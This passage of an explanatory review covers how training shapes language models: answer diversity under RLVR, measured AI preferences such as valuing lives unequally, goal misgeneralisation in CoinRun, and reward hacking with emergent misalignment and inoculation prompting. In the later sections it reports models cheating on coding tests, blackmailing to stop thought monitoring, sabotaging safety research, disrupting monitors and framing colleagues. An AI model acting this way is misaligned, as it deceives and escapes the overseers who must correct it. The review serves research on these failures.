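| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

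Partial credit greatly helped with some rare behaviours, but not with those that never appeared in the tests before training. Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. Their results support this for behaviours that started with success rates of about 0.5% and 4%, but not for those with a measured rate of zero.

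Other factors besides coverage also matter. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B began with similar success rates on different tasks, but the all-or-nothing reward worked almost perfectly for one and poorly for the other.

The model trained to avoid the right answer made progress under partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for either completing all five steps without the right final answer or answering 118, a known near miss. It may therefore have learned most of the solution while still avoiding the right answer, 117. Partial credit can move a model towards a solution without getting it all the way there. Someone also has to know which steps to reward. These experiments tested the model on the one problem it had trained on.

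### Why training makes answers less varied

RLVR often makes a model's answers more alike, although maximizing the expected reward doesn't require this. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3, another correct solution 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6. The expected reward is highest when the wrong answer has zero probability, regardless of how the probability is divided between the two correct solutions.

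However, gradient descent favors the more common of the two correct solutions. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.4 here. The slope is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common solution and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one, so the common solution's score rises three times as fast and its lead grows. Small groups make this worse because they often contain no example of the rare solution.

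In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers to the same AIME problem began in an average of 15.6 different ways before reinforcement learning and 3.2 afterwards. For the base model with borrowed tokens, the average was 9.7. With one attempt per problem, this model was almost as accurate as the trained model, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore didn't depend on losing so much variety.

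Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce variety. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the original model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a chained question. Reinforcement learning raised that average to 46, while training by imitation lowered it to 15.

### When varied answers are necessary

Group-relative updates require varied outputs. If a model always gave the same answer to a problem, all eight answers would earn the same reward, even with partial credit, and every advantage would be zero. With an all-or-nothing reward, the group must contain both a right answer and a wrong one for any advantage to be nonzero.

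But the model doesn't have to depart from its training objective to produce this variety. The expected reward already includes rare answers, weighted by their probability, and it rises when a rare correct answer becomes more common.

The model also does not have to produce every new ability by chance before training can strengthen it. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on single steps, so no multi-step solution earned a reward during training. The models had to produce varied answers to the single-step problems, and they became able to solve longer problems because they got those steps right more often.

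## Where do language models' preferences come from?

Language models also gain preferences that nobody intended to give them. To find out whether a deviation from the training objective produced these preferences, researchers have to measure them and identify the stage of training at which they appeared.

### Measuring preferences with forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent.

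They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because models sometimes change their answers, the fit gives each outcome x a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance s(x). The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x) + s(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, suppose $500,000 has a mean of 2, a horse 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The table compares these predictions with a model whose choices go round in a circle:

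| Choice | Consistent model | Cyclic model |
|---|---|---|
| Money over horse | 84% | 84% |
| Horse over kayak | 84% | 84% |
| Money over kayak | 98% | 16% |

No utility function can reproduce the last column, because the money would need a higher mean utility than the horse, the horse a higher one than the kayak, and the kayak a higher one than the money. If a model's majority choices were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like this, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

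Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%. Utility functions also predicted choices better in more capable models, as measured by scores on the MMLU exam. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) found similar consistency in GPT-5.1, which avoided cycles 99.78% of the time in 102,960 choices between teaching scenarios. But a third of those scenarios followed a principle of good teaching and a third contradicted one, so a general preference for good teaching would alone make many of the choices consistent.

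Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would want. To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two groups have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in one group have the same utility as one life in the other, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christians' lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

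### Do these preferences affect anything else?

A model might answer A-or-B questions consistently without those answers reflecting much of what it does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* ranked the values that models expressed in their answers and used the rankings to predict further comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

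Those tests still measure only which option or value a model favours. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they gave the models four kinds of writing task, each presented as a competition, and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models that weren't told which outcome was on offer judged the texts.

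The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. A direct appeal improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they had room to improve. Harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they weren't simply ignoring the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. The models still had preferences in the sense used here, a stable tendency to choose, but these were much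 narrower than human desires.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned whether the choices themselves are as consistent as they look. A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In a made-up example, the versions would range from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

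A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better when allowed to reason before answering, but the largest did worse than the middle one. The largest model's result conflicts with the idea that coherence simply grows with size, although the comparison covers only three sizes in one model family.

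The pass rates are not comparable with the 1% rate of cycles. A series fails if the model's rate of choosing the outcome falls from 50% to 48% at a single step, which may not create a cycle. But a model that always rejects all seven versions passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out stable preferences between particular outcomes, but they suggest that a model's preferences can fit one list of outcomes well and still be inconsistent across similar outcomes.

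### The base model's influence

Any preferences a model has could come from pretraining or from the later stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next word, but from example conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Some developers first use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

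Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data was the reason. Similar post-training could have had the same effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for more direct evidence. Engineers usually build a reward model from an existing language model and train it with the loss

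ln(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ is the score of the better answer and r₂ the score of the worse one. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.31 if the better answer leads by 1. It depends only on differences within pairs. If no pair bears on whether "freedom" should score higher than "love", the starting model can decide.

Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists call agency, while the Gemma group favoured words about relationships, or communion. On average, the Gemma group's ten highest-scoring tokens included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.67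 about communion and 2.33 about agency for the Llama group.

The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of small Llama and Gemma models that had only been pretrained. To see whether it would last, the researchers built new reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 training pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but even then, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

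The new reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already received some post-training, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The evidence linking the difference to pretraining comes from the word probabilities. It is still unclear which features of the pretraining text or the networks produced the difference.

### Values that come with the example answers

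In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four Llama and Qwen base models and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. The researchers used two popular datasets whose main purpose is to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains artificial instructions and answers. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, getting close to its peak in the first 9% of training.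 The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive, while its neutral share hardly changed.

Preference optimisation on two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. They think the effects were usually weak because the better and worse answers in each pair tended to express similar values and differed mostly in style.

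To test this, they wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points on their measure. SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, left it unchanged because it penalised moving away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values if the pairs clearly differ in values and the method allows it.

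### Geopolitical bias

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the finished chat models their developers made from them. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. They used only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually got opposite answers, as consistent answers would be. The test covered 28 pairs of countries.

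The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base model scored −0.15 for China, where zero is neutral, and its chat model scored +2.91. These scores are log odds, so the chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the score in favour of the developer's country or region. Chinese developers' models usually became more favourable to China, and Western developers' models became less favourable to it.

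The broader pattern is weaker than the Qwen result. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounted for the size of the changes gave 3.2%. Qwen was the only chat model that clearly favoured China in English. The base models weren't all neutral. Excluding GLM, which was atypical, their scores ranged from −0.73 (odds of about two to one against China) to −0.15. Bladon and Bent add that a base model could have a bias that their questions didn't reveal.

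The title contrasts humans with data, but post-training also uses data, which people choose or create. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. The language of the prompt also affected the scores. The chat model from the French company Mistral scored −1.46 for France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French, though in English it gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

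### One model, several stages

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tested one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, at successive stages of post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. The final stage, RLVR, changed the model's values much less.

Sun and colleagues could partly predict the effect of DPO before it happened. For each pair of answers, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between the better answer and the worse one, then checked how closely that difference matched the direction associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that they came in exactly the same order. Most of the change was a drop in the model's tendency to refuse requests. The method may therefore have predicted this drop rather than many separate changes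 in values.

### How several stages can all matter

These results are compatible because the studies held different things fixed. Suppose two base models score 2 and 0 on some preference, and the same post-training moves each score halfway to 6, so they end at 4 and 3. Post-training caused all the change within each model, but the remaining difference between the models comes entirely from their base models.

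Christian and colleagues gave different starting models the same training, so they could detect what the starting models contributed. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on different data and did not study pretraining. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training. Each design can show that a stage matters, but can't rule out effects from the other stages.

The papers also measured different preferences. Pretraining text contains many uses of "love" and "freedom", while a developer may deliberately train a model to answer political questions in a certain way. These preferences need not come from the same stage of training.

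### Did a deviation come first?

Fitting the data is enough to explain much of the result of supervised fine-tuning. The training text already contained neutral or supportive answers, and the model learned from them without exploring, as in pretraining. The resulting stance may be unintended, but that doesn't explain how the model acquired it.

Mazeika and colleagues provide an even simpler case. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained another model to match the assembly's votes. As in next-word prediction, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the proportions in the data. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the new preferences carried over to scenarios outside the training data. The researchers wanted these preferences, but the experiment shows that a model can gain preferences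 that extend to new cases by fitting the answers it is given.

Training on fixed pairs of answers can also change a model's preferences without exploration. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, reversing the labels on the same pairs made DPO push the model towards opposition instead of support, though only part of the way. In the PPO runs, the model sampled its own answers, but an added penalty for changing the model held back any new preference.

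The difference between Llama and Gemma is harder to classify. It was already present after pretraining, so exploration didn't produce it. It may have persisted in the reward models because the preference pairs didn't determine the relative scores of some words, or because training stopped before the models reached the lowest loss they could, which would be a missed optimum. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

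None of these studies removed the noise in the updates, so we don't know whether the same preferences would form with exact slopes. Christian and colleagues, for example, computed each update from only 16 pairs. The developers of the chat models that Bladon and Bent studied may have used reinforcement learning on sampled answers during post-training, so exploration could have contributed to the geopolitical bias. The studies also don't cover game-playing agents that learn unintended goals, or models that misbehave broadly after reward hacking.

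The exchange rates between human lives are the least well explained of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues didn't trace them to particular training examples. The rates could reflect associations in the pretraining text, answers that people favoured during post-training, or an interaction between the two. To find out, researchers would have to retrain a model without the suspected examples and measure its exchange rates again.

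## Can an unintended preference form without departing from the training objective?

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

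The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right, because the coin often lay in that program's path. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay to its left.

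### Why training could not tell the two goals apart

In the training levels, an agent that seeks the coin earns the same reward as one that runs to the right, so the reward doesn't favour either goal. Similarly, the loss in the first section's example didn't distinguish dogs from grass.

More training levels of the same kind would not have helped, because both goals would earn the full reward even on an unlimited supply of them. The problem was that the test levels came from a different population, not that there was a gap between the empirical objective and the population objective.

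Something other than the reward must therefore determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or if the agent achieves it more often. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although following colour had never earned it more reward in training than following shape.

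"Run to the right" is only the researchers' description of what the agent learned. To test it against "run to the wall", they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the same goal. It gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

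### Variety that removes the unintended goal

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Placing it at random in more of the training levels increased that likelihood further.

Suppose running to the right collects a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. Ignoring levels where the agent dies, seeking the coin and running to the right both earn 10 points per level when every coin is at the end. When 2% of the coins are placed randomly, seeking the coin still earns 10 points, but running to the right earns 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55) = 9.91 on average. By this rough calculation, the objective now slightly favours the intended goal.

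Varied training levels only help if they separate the two goals. The original levels had many layouts, but the coin was always at the end. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using that corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar effect when they changed the length of a game. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one if a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. An agent trained on 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games experienced play both with and without monsters, and it behaved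 almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

In this case, the training data contained evidence against the unintended goal, because the agent never earned a point for a shield. The agent may therefore have scored slightly below the optimum. The CoinRun agent could have reached its optimum despite its unintended goal, since running to the right was as good as seeking the coin in training.

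Shah and colleagues also found an example in which no weights changed. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample conversations in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The sample conversations were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

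More recently, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested whether such agents pursue a substitute goal or are merely confused. It scored agents on both the intended goal and the substitute in levels where the two differed. Agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the substitute, although the substitute had played no part in their training.

The CoinRun experiment shows that an unintended goal can form without reducing the agent's reward, and that it may go unnoticed until the situation changes. The agent explored during training and its objective included a small entropy bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that such a goal can form without either.

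### When cheating earns the reward

In reward hacking, unlike goal misgeneralisation, the unintended behaviour scores well on the written reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to the main reinforcement learning methods for language models, which all train on signals that only approximate what people want.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after their models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

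Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that the expected answers were wrong and an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and the prompt included hints about both tricks. They trained the model with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier.

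They then measured misbehaviour in situations unrelated to programming problems. In one, the model learned that a new system would soon monitor its thoughts, and it had information it could use for blackmail to stop this. In another, it worked for a trading firm that would give its AI program more influence if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation. An automated auditor also tested the model in 101 other scenarios.

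Wider misbehaviour rose at about the same time as hacking. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly 100% of their answers. Misbehaviour did not rise similarly in runs where the model never learned to hack. Training on the same problems with the loopholes removed also prevented most of the misbehaviour, which is better evidence that hacking helped cause it and didn't just precede it.

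The effect is less reliable in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Some learned about the hacks from the prompt, and others from artificial documents that they had trained on beforehand. Most of the models learned to hack, but their misbehaviour varied greatly between tests. These are some of the runs with the most misbehaviour:

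| Model | Source of the hacks | Overall misbehaviour | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion weights | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo, 32 billion weights | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion weights | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion weights, first seed | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo, 7 billion weights, second seed | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |

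The high scores in the last two rows are not all due to hacking, since the same model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when Golechha and colleagues trained it with the hacks disabled. Reward hacking can lead to broad misbehaviour, but it doesn't always.

### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

Jose and Stastny repeated their training with added text in the prompt, including the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but when they tested it without this prompt, it misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack.

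Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that it reduced wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's original experiment. But Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. In their comparison, the models that misbehaved most on two of the tests had been trained with such prompts.

Where the method works, it changes what the model learns from an act without changing the act. Both versions of Jose and Stastny's model learned to cheat on the same problems for the same reward, but one had permission and the other didn't. Only the version without permission became broadly misaligned, so the cheating alone can't explain the misalignment.

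Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to hack rewards in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even when someone argued against it. But once it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. Its combined misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

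They think pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that the documents changed what the model said without breaking this link. A second experiment showed that documents could create a new link. It used 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, a model used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone.

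### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment does not require reinforcement learning. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński and colleagues describe how the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a set of ordinary questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

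Here the model learned from fixed text, as in pretraining, so it did not have to produce any insecure code before training could reinforce it. It could fit that text perfectly and still change its behavior on other questions, as a small calculation shows. Suppose s + c measures how badly a model behaves on coding questions, and s alone measures how badly it behaves on all others. s and c both start at zero, and fitting the training examples perfectly requires s + c = 1.

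With the squared error (s + c − 1)², the slope is the same for s and c, so gradient descent raises them equally until each is 0.5. The model then fits its training data exactly, but its behaviour on other questions has also changed by 0.5. The values s = 0 and c = 1 would fit just as well without this side effect, so, as in CoinRun, the objective does not determine which solution the model learns.

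Real models have many more possible solutions, but the evidence suggests that the broad ones are easy to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) varied how the step size changed during training, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better on other questions, and found no strong example. This makes it less likely that the broad change is just a sign of incomplete training.

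The best-supported explanation is that the change spreads to questions the model already represents similarly to the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged a model's internal activity on the training questions before fine-tuning, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 other questions was from that average. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the average usually led to more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

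This shows the spread is partly predictable before it happens. But Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and used the layer that gave the best result, so their method would predict individual answers less well. In all of the four datasets except insecure code, the closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer.

A popular alternative is that fine-tuning gives the model an "evil persona", a general character that shows up everywhere. Researchers have found internal features that seem to control such a character. Li and colleagues object that the effect depends too much on the data for this explanation. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The internal directions they associated with misalignment were similar for bad medical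 and bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 is identical) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

The two accounts can be combined. Similarity could determine which questions the change affects, and associations from pretraining could determine how the model behaves on those questions. Jose and Stastny's experiment with permission fits this combination, because the same hack had different effects depending on what the model associated it with.

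*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of such broad generalisation an open question and reports that measured rates change substantially with the judge and the scoring threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the answers in the datasets differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could again switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

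### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Common fixes may hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when a prompt told it to answer as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% with 20% insecure code.

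The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes, and the rest were normal recipes for other food. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues explain that a model can lower its loss by changing its behaviour in general or only in certain contexts. In the calculation above, adding ordinary conversations that require s = 0 moves the solution to s = 0 and c = 1. The model then fits both kinds of data perfectly and behaves well on ordinary questions, but a coding cue produces the full effect.

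Inoculation prompts can become cues too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a different experiment, even a prompt with the opposite meaning sometimes brought back the behaviour that the original prompt had suppressed.

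One explanation of why these prompts help is that they make the unwanted behaviour likely before training begins, so the model has little left to learn. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the researchers removed the instruction. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 99%, the loss from choosing Spanish falls from 4.6 to 0.01. In a discussion of a companion paper, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project favoured this kind of explanation over the idea that the model stays obedient because the prompt permits the behaviour.

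The other explanation is that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt can have this effect, even an arbitrary one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time with a prompt that encouraged cheating and almost never without that prompt.

Both processes probably contribute. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that strong prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that prompts describing the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing, which is hard to explain if the prompt is only a cue.

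Dubiński and colleagues used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so their results may not fully apply to reinforcement learning. But they report a similar pattern in Anthropic's original experiment. After further safety training, the reward-hacking models behaved well in ordinary conversations, but in some tests where they acted as agents, up to 70% of their earlier misbehaviour remained.

### Did unusual behaviour spread, or did the objective reward it?

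Reward hacking partly fits the idea that novelty begins with an unusual act. GRPO can reinforce a hack only after the model has written one, and other misbehaviour also increased as hacking became common. But the prompt contained hints about the hacks, so the model did not have to discover them by chance.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of deviation in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They argue that reward hacking emerges when training drifts away from a stable path. In their mathematics experiments, the direction of the weight updates changed much more in runs that led to hacking than in clean runs. Limiting the updates to directions from clean runs delayed the hacking.

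But this drift away from how a clean run develops need not be a departure from the written reward. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, an honest program failed the faulty tests and a hack passed them, so the model got closer to its objective by cheating. A method that blocks the hack has to stop the model from following that reward in some directions.

The wider misbehaviour needs a separate explanation, since nobody rewarded it. The training problems gave the model no chance to frame a colleague or disable a monitor, so the objective did not cover those situations, just as the CoinRun reward did not cover coins in the middle of a level. The model's behaviour there depended on how it generalised, and changing the prompt could alter this while the rewarded hacks stayed the same.

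Golechha and colleagues got both hacking and wider misbehaviour without penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, so an added penalty was not responsible either. In their comparison, there was less misbehaviour with a penalty. Noise is harder to rule out because the updates in all these experiments were estimated from samples.

The idea that an unusual act has to come first does not describe the other cases well. In the insecure-code experiment, the training text already contained the unusual behaviour, and the model only had to fit it. In CoinRun, the agent did what its designers wanted in every training level it completed, and its preference for running to the right looked like a preference for coins.
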